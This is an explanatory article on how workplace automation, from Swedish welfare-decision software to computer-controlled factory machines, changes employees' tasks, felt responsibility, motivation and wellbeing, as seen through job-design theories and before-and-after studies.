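# How workplace automation changes task responsibility, motivation and wellbeing

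## Job design and the ways automation changes it

Workplace automation is the transfer of tasks from employees to machines or software. It usually takes over part of a job and leaves the employee with the rest, plus any new work it creates. Psychologists, economists and sociologists study how this changes employees' tasks, responsibilities, motivation and wellbeing.

The question of how automation changes jobs is older than computers. Parker (2014) recounts in *Beyond Motivation* that coal miners once worked a coal face in small, self-managed groups. After conveyor belts and coal-cutting tools arrived, 40 to 50 men worked a whole seam, each repeating a single manual task under supervision. Conflict rose and productivity fell.

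### A welfare caseworker before and after

Swedish municipalities pay social assistance, a last-resort benefit for people who cannot support themselves. Before automation, a caseworker read the application, checked the applicant's income and expenses against documents, calculated the amount and wrote the decision. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first Swedish municipality to automate these decisions. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) describes how an application moved through the new process.

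The applicant fills in a web form and picks a time to meet a caseworker who specialises in helping people find work. The software then logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies the details from the form into a spreadsheet and compares them with other agencies' records. It also checks that the applicant has a current plan for finding work, and it generates a decision. A manager said the software's instructions came from a film of a caseworker doing the job. According to municipal reports, the software handled 85% of digital applications at least in part and 30% entirely.

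Caseworkers kept the work plans, the appeals and the complicated refusals. Caseworkers who decide on applications no longer meet the applicants, and one said that staff could now concentrate on the rules instead of on people who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. Some colleagues had resisted the new division of work early on. These findings come from eleven interviews, several with politicians and managers who had a stake in the model, so they are better evidence of what the software does than of how caseworkers in general feel about it.

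Trelleborg is no longer unusual in using this kind of software. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 10% of Swedish municipalities use it. Israel's welfare ministry has introduced an AI system to reduce social workers' administrative load, according to i24NEWS's *The end of bureaucratic delays?* (2026).

### Job design and its measures

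Job design, or work design, is the content and organisation of a job's tasks, responsibilities, decisions and relationships. An older definition, which Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) trace to the psychologists Hackman and Oldham, centred on the tasks and responsibilities that an employer assigns. The current definition is broader because, as Parker points out, employees also start activities that nobody assigned to them. In Parker's example of a police officer's job, someone has to decide which activities belong together, which decisions officers make and which their supervisors make, and how much routine work to include so that the complex work does not overwhelm people.

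Researchers describe a job's design by its characteristics. Job demands are those that require effort, such as workload or time pressure. Job resources are those that help workers, such as autonomy and support from colleagues. Automation can change both at once, so a job may become less tiring but also give workers less autonomy.

No single question captures a whole job design. Questionnaires ask about its characteristics, and about the employee's state of mind, one at a time:

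| Term | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do the work | "Do you decide on the order in which you do things?" |
| Skill variety | The range of different skills a job uses | "My job calls for many different skills." |
| Felt responsibility | The sense that the outcome of the work depends on oneself | "Whether this work turns out well depends on me." |
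| Intrinsic motivation | Wanting to do a task for its own sake, without regard to pay or pressure | "I do this work because I find it interesting." |
| Wellbeing (job satisfaction) | How content employees are with their job | "All in all, how satisfied are you with your job?" |
| Wellbeing (burnout) | Lasting exhaustion from work | "How often does your work leave you emotionally drained?" |

The autonomy item comes from the *Job Control Questionnaire*, which uses answers from "not at all" to "a great deal" and also includes an item on whether employees set their own pace. The other items illustrate the usual style.

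Wellbeing has two rows because it is a broad term for how employees feel and function. Studies measure it as job satisfaction, life satisfaction, stress, burnout, a sense of meaning, or health. These measures can diverge. For example, a caseworker may like the job but sleep badly because of it.

Employees' ratings of their jobs are perceptions, and critics have long objected that colleagues' attitudes can influence them. Parker concludes that these attitudes do have an influence, but that the actual features of the job matter more and that employees' ratings agree well with those of outside observers.

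### Duties, feelings and blame

"Responsibility" has several meanings in this research, and automation can change one without changing the others. Task responsibility means the duties a job includes and the results its holder answers for. In Trelleborg, automation took over much of the caseworkers' calculating, and planning applicants' routes into work became a larger part of their duties.

Felt responsibility is an employee's sense that they personally affect the results of their work. An employee can have many duties and still lack this sense. In the job characteristics model, the best-known theory of motivating work, felt responsibility is one of the links between a job's design and the employee's motivation.

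Automation also raises the question of who is blamed for errors in automated decisions. Trelleborg's caseworkers understood that the software had relieved them of some responsibility for decisions, but they worried about being blamed for refusals if they helped too actively with appeals. A civil servant at the help desk would print the decision and explain how to appeal, but would not write the appeal, because staff could not take responsibility for one that failed.

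One principle in the field is that people should answer only for processes they can understand, predict and influence. In *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, Parker and Grote (2020) describe how this principle becomes harder to follow as systems grow more opaque, and why some researchers would move accountability from operators to system designers and the organisations that run the systems. An employee who signs off proposals without any means of checking them is blamed for outcomes they cannot control.

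Factory researchers also use the term "production responsibility" for the cost of the errors or lost output that an operator's lapse could cause. This responsibility can be high in a job with very few duties, such as watching one expensive machine.

### Four changes to a job

Automation can remove some of the tasks in a job, but it rarely removes all of them. When software reads an X-ray, as Parker and Grote note, someone still has to order the image, set up the machine, talk to the patient and send the bill. Before software can take over a task, people must describe it in steps that a program can follow, and the description may leave out part of the work. Andersson, Hallin and Ivory (2021), in *Unpacking the digitalisation of public services*, observed a Swedish municipality doing this for applications for safety alarms, the wrist-worn buttons with which elderly people call for help. Case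 officers wrote their actions on sticky notes, and a process leader arranged the notes in a single line, even where an officer said that several steps happened "in one go". Nobody wrote a note about calming or supporting a client, so the task given to the software did not include that part of the officers' work.

Automation can also add monitoring work, in which people watch an automated system and step in when it fails. When designers automate every task they can, people do whatever is left. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", which Parker and Grote discuss, argued that the operator still matters because designers make mistakes, but that an operator who no longer does the easy parts of a task may find the difficult parts harder. Bainbridge also wrote that people can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour before their attention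 fades. Office staff face milder versions of these problems when they review proposed decisions or help the public through a web form.

Automation can also change who makes decisions. Parker (2018), in *Work Design*, cites a study of purchasing staff at a large Scandinavian car company. These staff had enjoyed a high level of responsibility, autonomy and social contact. After a global purchasing system was introduced, they mainly followed standard procedures, needed less skill and faced more bureaucracy. Parker and Grote, however, describe a study of firms in which information technology was associated with more autonomy for workers and local managers, while communication technology was associated with less.

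Finally, automation can change the pace or volume of the remaining work. Organisations may use the time that software saves to handle more cases, hold longer meetings or reduce staff. In the municipality that Andersson and colleagues studied, the project's goals included giving officers more time for "other qualified work tasks", but neither the documents nor the managers specified which tasks. Some time-saving systems add work. Because of a new personnel system, one multinational manufacturer expected all employees to administer their own travel, leave and overtime claims.

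### Kinds of automation

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move, weld or assemble objects. Economists track robotisation, the growth in the number of industrial robots per worker in an industry or region.

Office process automation takes over clerical routines roughly as robots take over assembly. Its usual form, robotic process automation, is software that operates other programs as a human user would, collecting data from one system and acting on it in another. It follows rules that people define beforehand and does not learn new ones, so Andersson and colleagues consider it more comparable to an industrial robot than to artificial intelligence.

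Decision support is software that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. In the welfare version described in Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, the software carries out part of the investigation and proposes a decision, which a social worker may review. In practice, the line between decision support and full automation is unclear. Trelleborg's software handled 30% of digital applications by itself, which goes beyond support, but a manager there counted the caseworker's meeting with the applicant as part of the decision.

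Generative AI produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction, using patterns learned from very large collections of examples rather than steps written in advance. It can therefore draft a case summary or a letter without the template that rule-following software would need, but its output varies and someone may have to check it.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate employees' work. It acts on the worker more than on the task. Ride-hailing is the familiar example, but Parker and Grote also mention algorithms that match subway workers to maintenance jobs and others that evaluate call-centre agents' calls. Employees often cannot influence the result.

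### Why one technology can produce different jobs

Parker and Grote's central argument is that you cannot predict what a job will become just from the kind of technology introduced. They reviewed research on how technology affects autonomy, skill use, feedback, social contact and job demands, and found both good and bad effects on each. In their account, which effects employees experience depends on features of the technology, the skills of the staff, the organisation's strategy and managers' choices.

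In one of their hospital examples, the technologists who ran the CT scanners introduced in the 1980s gained influence at one hospital, while radiologists remained more central at another. In a later case, a surgical robot at first left the scrub nurses with little to do except lay out instruments and clean up. Then a trainee surgeon who wanted time at the robot's console asked a senior nurse to take his place as assistant. The nurse became very good at it, and in time, without anyone having planned it, the nurses' role grew larger than it had been before the robot and included handling instruments inside the patient's body.

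These cases show that the technology alone did not determine the outcome. A study that compares automated with non-automated workplaces therefore measures the combined effect of the technology and the management decisions that came with it. The cases do not show how much of the variation between workplaces comes from job design and how much from the technology, and the review does not estimate this. They also do not show that employees get to choose how their jobs are designed. Skilled workers with bargaining power secure the benefits more often than others, but not always. The case officers with the sticky notes helped redesign their work, but they could not prevent changes that they thought would harm their role and the service, because the software needed a linear sequence of steps and the project treated this as non-negotiable.

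### Traditional industries and their comparison

"Traditional industries" is a loose label for long-established industries other than manufacturing and transport, mainly farming, mining, care, offices and public services. All of them involve management work.

Much of the older evidence comes from manufacturing and transport, which makes them a useful comparison. According to Parker and Grote, most research on technology and skill concerns aviation, and it documents well how pilots lose manual flying skills in highly automated aircraft. The industrial robots that economists count are in factories. It is uncertain whether findings from these settings apply to work such as welfare casework. A pilot monitors long stretches in which nothing happens and may then have seconds to act. When welfare software makes a mistake, it may affect one applicant at a time, and the caseworker may hear of it only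 when an appeal arrives.

### Study designs and effect sizes

Much of the disagreement about automation and work arises because researchers compare people in different ways. The cleanest method is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the technology. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the technology. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* reports that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomised which child-protection workers had access to an algorithm when allocating investigations. Access reduced children's hospitalisations related to maltreatment, and the same design can measure effects on the workers.

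Comparing a workplace before and after automation doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because other things change too. Stranz and colleagues compared 800 social assistance cases from four Swedish municipalities, half from before the software arrived and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, but use of the software was not significantly related to the outcome. Someone who looked only at the two averages would probably have blamed the software. A comparison group helps account for other changes. If job satisfaction falls by 0.5 points in an office that automates and by 0.3 points in a similar office that does not, the better estimate of the effect is a fall of 0.2 points.

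A cross-sectional survey collects answers from many people at one point in time. It is cheap and can cover a whole country, but it cannot show which of two related conditions came first. If employees who work with AI are happier, the AI may have made them happier, or employers may have given it to people who already had better jobs.

Panel data cover the same people, firms or regions over several years. Researchers can then compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. This removes the influence of anything stable, such as temperament or schooling, but not of things that change at the same time as the technology, such as a new manager.

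Economists often use an instrumental variable, which shifts how much automation a workplace gets but affects employees in no other way. To study robots in one country, they commonly use the number of robots that the same industries installed abroad. Suppose that regions with a high value on this measure have 2 more robots per 1,000 workers than other regions, and that job satisfaction there is 0.1 points lower. Dividing −0.1 by 2 gives an estimated effect of −0.05 points per extra robot per 1,000 workers. This estimate is valid only if the instrument affects employees solely through automation, which researchers cannot prove from the data alone. A worldwide slump in car sales, for instance, could change both robot purchases abroad and job satisfaction in car-making towns at home.

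Studies also use different scales, so researchers convert results into a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation, pooled across the groups. If employees with a new system rate their job satisfaction at 6.6 out of 10, those without it at 7.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average member of the higher group above about 58% of the lower group. The same difference in points can give a larger d in a laboratory study of students than in a study of a national workforce, because the students tend to be more alike and so have a smaller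 standard deviation.

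## What theories of work predict

Explaining why people changed takes a theory of how work affects them, because an effect size only shows how much they changed. The main theories are older than today's office software, and several grew out of factory studies. Each still predicts what happens to employees when software takes over their routine tasks and they stay on to check its output, a common result of automation.

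### The job characteristics model

In the job characteristics model, five features of a job produce three psychological states, and those states make people want to do the job well. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, linked the features to the states as follows:

| Job feature | What it covers | State it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different skills the work uses | The work feels meaningful |
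| Task identity | Whether the employee completes a whole piece of work with a visible result | The work feels meaningful |
| Task significance | How much the work affects other people | The work feels meaningful |
| Autonomy | Freedom to schedule the work and choose the procedure | The employee feels responsible for the results |
| Feedback | How clearly the work itself shows whether it is going well | The employee knows the results |

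Two jobs that need similar skill can differ in task significance. In Hackman and Oldham's example, people who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes are more likely to find their work meaningful than people who fill boxes with paper clips.

Employees feel good when they learn that they personally did well at something they care about, and this feeling leads them to try to do well again. This cycle stops if any of the three states is missing. For example, a caseworker who never hears what happened to an applicant cannot take pleasure in having decided well. Hackman and Oldham called the motivation this cycle produces "internal motivation". It is close to intrinsic motivation, but it depends on performing well and includes feeling bad after performing poorly. The model also predicts higher job satisfaction, better work, and fewer absences and resignations.

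### A caseworker's score before and after software

Hackman and Oldham combined the five features into one number, the motivating potential of a job:

$$\text{motivating potential} = \frac{\text{skill variety} + \text{task identity} + \text{task significance}}{3} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{feedback}$$

Employees rate each feature from 1 to 7, so the result can range from 1 to 343 (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001, *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*). The scores below are invented and describe a welfare caseworker's job before automation and under two ways of using the same software. In one, the office splits each case among several people and the software steers the decision. In the other, each caseworker still handles whole cases.

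| | Before software | Split cases | Whole cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Task identity | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Feedback | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Motivating potential** | **113** | **100** | **150** |
| Simple sum | 26 | 24 | 28 |

The original job scores (5 + 6 + 6)/3 × 5 × 4, or about 113. Feedback improves in both versions because the software reports outcomes sooner. In the version with split cases, the losses in task identity and autonomy outweigh that gain.

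The simple sum ranks the three jobs in the same order, but the gain and the loss are both two points, whereas on the multiplied score the gain is nearly three times the loss. The two methods differ most when a job has almost no autonomy. Suppose a caseworker who only clicks to confirm decisions has a job that scores 3, 5, 6, 1 and 7, where the 1 is for autonomy. Its motivating potential is 33, a third of the score for split cases, but its sum is 22, only two points lower than the sum for split cases.

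The evidence favours adding the ratings of a job's characteristics over multiplying them. In Hackman and Oldham's own data, internal motivation had a correlation of 0.46 with the multiplied score and 0.51 with the plain sum. Hackman and Oldham considered the difference too small to matter in practice, but warned that multiplying can magnify errors in the ratings. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and, according to Boonzaier and colleagues, found that the sum predicted work outcomes better. A study of 1,193 male manual workers in Ontario also favoured the sum. Ordinary samples may include few jobs with almost no autonomy, so they are a weak test of whether such a lack cancels the value of a job's other characteristics. For other jobs, there is little reason to think that losing some autonomy has this effect.

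The model's broader claim has more support. Hackman and Oldham tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations, and found that employees in jobs with higher motivating potential were more motivated and more satisfied. Employees described their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, which may have inflated this link. Motivating potential was much more weakly related to managers' ratings of the employees' work, with a correlation of 0.24. A later meta-analysis, which pooled 259 studies, confirmed that the job features in the model are associated with satisfaction and motivation. Parker reports that the features were linked to these outcomes mainly through the sense that the work is meaningful, and that only autonomy was related to objectively measured performance.

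Hackman and Oldham's model predicts that, of its five job features, only autonomy makes people feel responsible for their work. In their data, however, all five were about equally related to felt responsibility. If those relationships are causal, an office could weaken caseworkers' sense of responsibility by splitting up cases or hiding the outcomes, even if it left all their formal discretion in place.

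If automation removes routine tasks and leaves only monitoring, the job characteristics model predicts lower motivation, because the employee uses fewer skills and no longer completes a whole piece of work. It predicts higher motivation if harder cases replace the routine tasks and the employee sees them through. The model doesn't include workload, so it can't be used to predict exhaustion.

### Demands and control

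Workload is central to the demand-control model. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) objected that researchers had counted both time pressure and decision-making as "demands", although he expected time pressure to cause strain and decision-making to relieve it. He separated job demands from decision latitude, which combines how much say workers have over their work with how much they use their skills.

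Karasek expected exhaustion and depression in high-strain jobs, which combine high demands with low latitude. In active jobs, where both are high, people learn. In passive jobs, where both are low, he expected people to become less active and solve fewer problems. Low-strain jobs combine low demands with high latitude.

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. He left women out because housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health. In the United States, an estimated 43% of men in the highest-strain tenth of jobs had severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17% in the lowest-strain tenth. The Swedish figures were 30% and 11%. Men in passive jobs were not much more likely to have these symptoms, but they were more often dissatisfied with their jobs.

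The Swedish survey also interviewed the same men in 1968 and 1974. Symptoms generally rose with age, but they fell among men whose jobs had become less straining. A fixed trait such as temperament can't easily explain that drop. Karasek added that many changes in job content come from automation, data processing or reorganisation rather than the worker's choice.

For an employee who now monitors software, the model's prediction depends on how the employer uses the time saved. If nothing fills that time, the job becomes passive, and the employee grows dissatisfied without much strain. If the employer doubles the caseload and the software makes the decisions, the job becomes high-strain. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the model was meant for chronic stressors that are not initially life-threatening, so it applies better to a caseworker's backlog than to a pilot's emergency.

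Researchers have argued for decades over whether demands and latitude interact, meaning that latitude helps more when demands are high. Karasek's simplest version defines strain as demands minus latitude. This formula includes no interaction, because an extra point of latitude lowers strain by one point whether demands are high or low. Karasek found only moderate evidence of an interaction in the data on exhaustion and depression. Wall, Jackson and colleagues (1996) noted in *The demands-control model of job strain* that researchers had often found separate effects of demands and latitude but had found the interaction less consistently.

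The largest test, *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu, 2021), pooled 77 samples with more than 141,000 participants and had similar results. Demands, control and social support each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain, and in almost all cases the interactions between them added nothing meaningful to the prediction of strain. An employer who gives overloaded staff more control over their work can therefore expect to reduce strain somewhat, but the heavy workload will still do harm.

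### Resources and psychological needs

The job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed in 2001, extends this approach to any demand and any resource. High demands wear people out, while resources keep them engaged, meaning energetic and absorbed in the work. Automation can change both at once. When Trelleborg separated decisions on applications from meetings with applicants, the caseworkers who decide lost an emotional demand and perhaps also a resource, contact with the people they help. The model predicts that they will be less exhausted but also less engaged, and a single question about job satisfaction could miss both changes.

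The model is hard to refute because it is so broad. Researchers can label almost any job feature a demand or a resource once they have seen the results, so a test is informative only if they choose the labels beforehand. Demands also differ in kind, and Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found that strain was more closely related to those that hinder people than to those that challenge them. On this basis, clearing a stream of false alarms should be more wearing than working on a difficult appeal, even if both take the same amount of time.

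In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection to others), and that intrinsic motivation grows when an activity meets these needs. Autonomy here means acting willingly, not having many decisions to make. A caseworker has autonomy in this sense when she follows a software recommendation because she understands and agrees with it, but not when she has the right to overrule the software and expects trouble for doing so.

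Monitoring an automated system threatens competence in particular. Employees do nothing that shows skill while the system works, and they may be out of practice when it fails. The theory therefore predicts that automating routine tasks will weaken intrinsic motivation unless the remaining work gives people something to be good at. Experimenters have since examined this prediction by measuring people's motivation after they use AI.

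### Responsibility for expensive mistakes

None of these theories includes the consequences of an error as a separate factor. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) included them in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, which covers operators of computer-controlled factory machines. Their framework has four job characteristics: control, cognitive demand, production responsibility and social interaction. They expected these to affect system performance, operator strain and job satisfaction differently, so a change that improves one outcome might not improve the others.

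*New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, by Jackson, Wall and colleagues, provides measures for most of this. It separates control over timing from control over methods, and the demand of monitoring from the demand of solving problems. The second distinction fills a gap in Karasek's scale. His American questions asked whether people had to work fast or hard and whether they were short of time. An operator monitoring a quiet screen could answer no to all of them and still find the concentration tiring.

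A small factory study shows why the theory should include the cost of errors. In *Double machine operation and psychological strain* (1989), operators of computer-controlled drilling machines rotated between running one machine, running two, and running two with high responsibility for the products. Running a second machine raised strain only when responsibility was high. Because the same operators worked under all three conditions, stable differences between people cannot explain the result. But the study did not test one machine with high responsibility, so it is unclear whether high responsibility alone would have raised strain.

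This line of research suggests that employees left with monitoring feel strain when errors are costly, even if they have little to do. This could apply to a clerk who approves large payments all day as much as to a machine operator. Much may depend on whether employees can correct faults themselves or must call a specialist. Wall, Corbett and colleagues examined both arrangements in a factory redesign study, *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*.

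### Deskilling or restored control

Psychologists usually take the division of work as given and study its effects, while sociologists have asked who decides it and who gains from it. Two American books gave opposite answers.

Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) compared work in printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals. Printers controlled their own craft, textile workers tended machines, and car workers had the least freedom because the assembly line set their pace. In the chemical plants, the most automated of the four, Blauner found that control had partly returned. Operators watched over a continuous process, moved about, set much of their own pace and were responsible for keeping the plant running. He expected freedom at work to fall as craft gave way to the assembly line and rise again with advanced automation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of automation,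 because chemical workers also had steadier employment than car workers.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) rejected this optimism. Braverman started from scientific management, which Frederick Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century. Under this method, managers analyse a task, break it into simple elements, train employees to carry these out and closely monitor whether they comply (Parker, *Does the Evidence and Theory Support the Good Work Design Principles?*). Braverman argued that employers do this to gain control as well as speed. In his account, workers become cheaper and easier to replace once managers plan the work, and machinery completes the transfer of control to management because the knowledge workers used to have is built into the machinery. He expected office work to go the same way as factory work.

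Each account fits some of the Swedish welfare offices. The case officers with the sticky notes closely resemble the workers Braverman described. Trelleborg's caseworkers gave up calculating and kept the planning meetings with applicants, which is closer to what Blauner expected. Neither thesis explains why offices end up with different arrangements.

### The ironies of automation

Blauner was most hopeful about the operator who oversees an automatic process. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people could hardly do this kind of job well. Automation can leave operators with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support.

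One of these duties is to take over when the automatic system fails, and automation undermines the skills this requires. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, when they need more skill than usual. They also lose knowledge of the process, since people keep such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have.

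Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to an emergency has no time to do this. This is less of a problem in offices, where a caseworker can usually read the file before deciding, though the loss of knowledge affects caseworkers just as much.

Checking the computer is also difficult if an employer installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. No person can then verify each decision as it happens, so the employee can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would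 otherwise switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge drew her argument mostly from process plants and aircraft, and the article does not test it. In one study she cites, operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or by good automatic equipment. Some of the benefit that other theories attribute to personal control may therefore come from working with a system that behaves predictably. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the same problems Bainbridge described in three fields that depend on technology, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office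 staff who monitor AI agents.

### Where the predictions part

The theories all predict that employees who lose variety and discretion will be less satisfied. They differ on whether monitoring that rarely requires action causes strain. Karasek's model classes it as a passive job, with dissatisfaction but little strain. Research in the tradition of Wall and colleagues suggests that strain will appear when a lapse would be expensive. To test these predictions against each other, a researcher has to measure strain and satisfaction separately and record how much an error costs.

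The theories also differ over responsibility. In the job characteristics model, feeling responsible for results motivates employees, but in Bainbridge's account and the drilling-machine study, responsibility is a burden when employees have too little skill or attention to meet it. If a survey's only question is "How much responsibility do you have?", its results can't separate these two effects and could suggest that responsibility is good, bad or irrelevant.

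Choice matters more in self-determination theory than in the others. Suppose two offices use the same software and divide the work the same way, but one lets staff decide when to consult the software and the other orders them to consult it. If staff in both offices describe their tasks and discretion the same way, the job characteristics model predicts equal motivation, while self-determination theory predicts more motivation in the office where staff use the software willingly.

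Blauner and Braverman disagree about whether automation gives workers more or less control over their work in the long run. If Blauner is right that advanced automation restores control, autonomy should be higher in the most automated workplaces than in partly automated ones. If Braverman is right, autonomy should keep falling as managers move knowledge into machines. If autonomy rose in some workplaces and fell in others with the same technology, that would count against both theories as general laws.

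The effect Bainbridge predicts would take longer to appear than the others. Employees notice at once when they lose variety or discretion, so a survey a few months after the software arrives could detect the effect. Skills fade more slowly, and experienced staff can cover for the loss until they leave. The same survey could find satisfied employees and a well-run office but miss the loss of skill, which might not show until someone has to decide a difficult case without the software years later.

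## Before-and-after studies in automated factories

Theories of work differ on whether responsibility motivates the people who run automated machines or wears them down. A British factory offered an unusually direct test because it changed its operators' responsibilities but not their machines.

### Who fixes the machine

Computer-controlled machines still jam and drift out of adjustment, and someone has to fix them. Under specialist control, operators load, unload and watch the machine, and call an engineer when it stops, whereas under operator control they deal with most faults themselves. Specialist control was more common when Wall and colleagues compared the two in their 1990 redesign study.

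*The psychosocial and health effects of workplace reorganisation* (Bambra, Egan and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as they moved from specialist to operator control. The final sample was 19 people, and the follow-up lasted 50 days. The company wanted better performance and trained the operators for their new duties. A working party of researchers and representatives from every grade oversaw the change, but some employees still resisted it.

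Downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" systems, where problems are frequent and hard to predict. Operators reported less work pressure and more intrinsic satisfaction (with the work itself). Their scores for general and job-related strain rose slightly, but the increases could have been due to chance.

This is strong evidence because the same people ran the same machines before and after, so neither new technology nor stable differences between people can explain the result.

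There was no comparison group, so something else that happened in those 50 days could have contributed to the results. The pattern across machines is weak evidence against this, because better raw materials, for example, should have helped the steady machines as well as the troublesome ones. But troublesome machines also have more downtime to lose, so the pattern only partly makes up for the lack of a second group of operators. Operators also got training and a voice in the redesign along with the responsibility, and either could have raised their satisfaction.

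With only 19 people, the study could have missed a change in strain. A before-and-after comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 0.7 of the standard deviation of individual changes, which is a large shift for 50 days. The study is decent evidence that operators felt less pressed and liked the work more, but weak evidence that the extra responsibility did them no harm.

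### Why the machines stopped less

Operator control could reduce downtime by shortening stoppages or by preventing them. Suppose a machine stops ten times a week for 30 minutes each time, and the operator spends 20 of those minutes waiting for an engineer. If operators make the same repair without the wait, weekly downtime falls from 300 minutes to 100, but the machine still stops ten times. If they instead learn what causes the faults and prevent half of them, the machine stops five times, and downtime falls to 150 minutes even if each stoppage still lasts 30 minutes.

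In 1991, Jackson and Wall reexamined the redesign data, looking at the number of stoppages separately from their length. Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, cites their work and a 1992 study of robot operators by Wall, Jackson and Davids as evidence that operators learn to anticipate and prevent faults. According to Knight and Parker's review *How work redesign interventions affect performance*, the robot operators also responded sooner to faults, which cut downtime, and gained specialist knowledge of how faults arose.

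Whether operators prevent faults or only fix them sooner matters for their job as well as for output. If the whole gain came from not having to wait for repairs, operators would be useful mainly because they are close to the machine. To prevent faults, they have to understand how it works. Clearing faults every day also gives them regular practice, which is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about loss of skill, although it doesn't prepare them for the rare failures that concerned her most.

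Responsibility doesn't always bring this learning. Leach, Jackson and Wall (2001), in *Realizing the potential of empowerment*, studied operators of complex technology who had taken on more fault management without the expected rise in performance. The researchers introduced a feedback intervention, which makes sense if responsibility improves performance mainly by helping operators prevent faults. Operators can learn little from an adjustment if they never find out whether it worked.

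Knight and Parker reviewed 55 studies of managers redesigning work in many industries. Performance improved in 39, results were mixed in 14, and performance worsened in two. In one of those two, productivity fell after employees took over more of their own scheduling. The reviewers suggest, among other possible explanations, that the employees had little wish for autonomy or that the change was too small to have the desired effect. They also concluded that enrichment helps most where work is uncertain, as in the 1990 study. An operator may have little to take control of on a machine that almost never fails.

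### When responsibility motivates and when it strains

In 1989, however, Martin and Wall found that operators suffered strain when their work required close attention and errors were costly. The results of the drilling-machine study from the same year were consistent with this.

These findings look like the opposite of the redesign study's, but the kind of responsibility added was also different. Under specialist control, an operator whose machine has stopped can only wait while output is lost. Letting the operator repair it provides a way to end the stoppage without making it any more expensive, which could explain why pressure fell as duties grew. The drilling-machine operators were given more to watch and more to lose, but no new way to prevent mistakes.

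Extra responsibility probably motivates people when it covers the causes of a result and they have the training and information to act on those causes. It probably strains them when it only makes lapses more expensive or requires more attention to avoid them. This is an inference from separate studies. None of them varied the cost of errors and the authority to correct them independently in the same factory, as a proper test would. Operators with full control over an extremely expensive machine may well find the job both motivating and exhausting.

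Parker's thesis adds evidence on how responsible workers felt, which the redesign study did not report. She asked shopfloor employees which problems they regarded as their own. In a company with narrow, traditional jobs, one operator said that "once I've done my job then its on to the next person". A second company introduced *kaizen*, a programme of continuous improvement, without giving workers more control, and their views of their role did not change. When a reorganisation gave employees more autonomy, they came to see more of the production process as their concern. Supervisors also gave better performance ratings to employees with this broader view. Telling workers that they are responsible for quality may therefore do little to make them feel responsible if engineers and managers still make all the decisions.

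### When a new production system takes control away

Alongside automation, manufacturers often adopt just-in-time production, a way of organising a factory in which each stage makes only what the next stage needs. This removes the stocks of parts between stages that would otherwise let a worker pause for a few minutes without holding up the next person.

Jackson and Martin (1996), in *Impact of just-in-time on job content, employee attitudes and well-being*, studied 44 workers over seven months, with a comparison group, when managers at a British factory introduced just-in-time production. Workers lost control over the timing of their work, felt more production pressure and became less satisfied with their jobs. Their control over methods, their use of skills and their psychological strain did not change.

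Strain did not change significantly here or in the 1990 redesign, even though pressure and satisfaction improved in one factory and worsened in the other, as the theories would predict. Both studies used the same twelve-question screening questionnaire for mental health. Either a modest change in someone's job has little effect on their general mental health, or these samples were too small to detect the effect.

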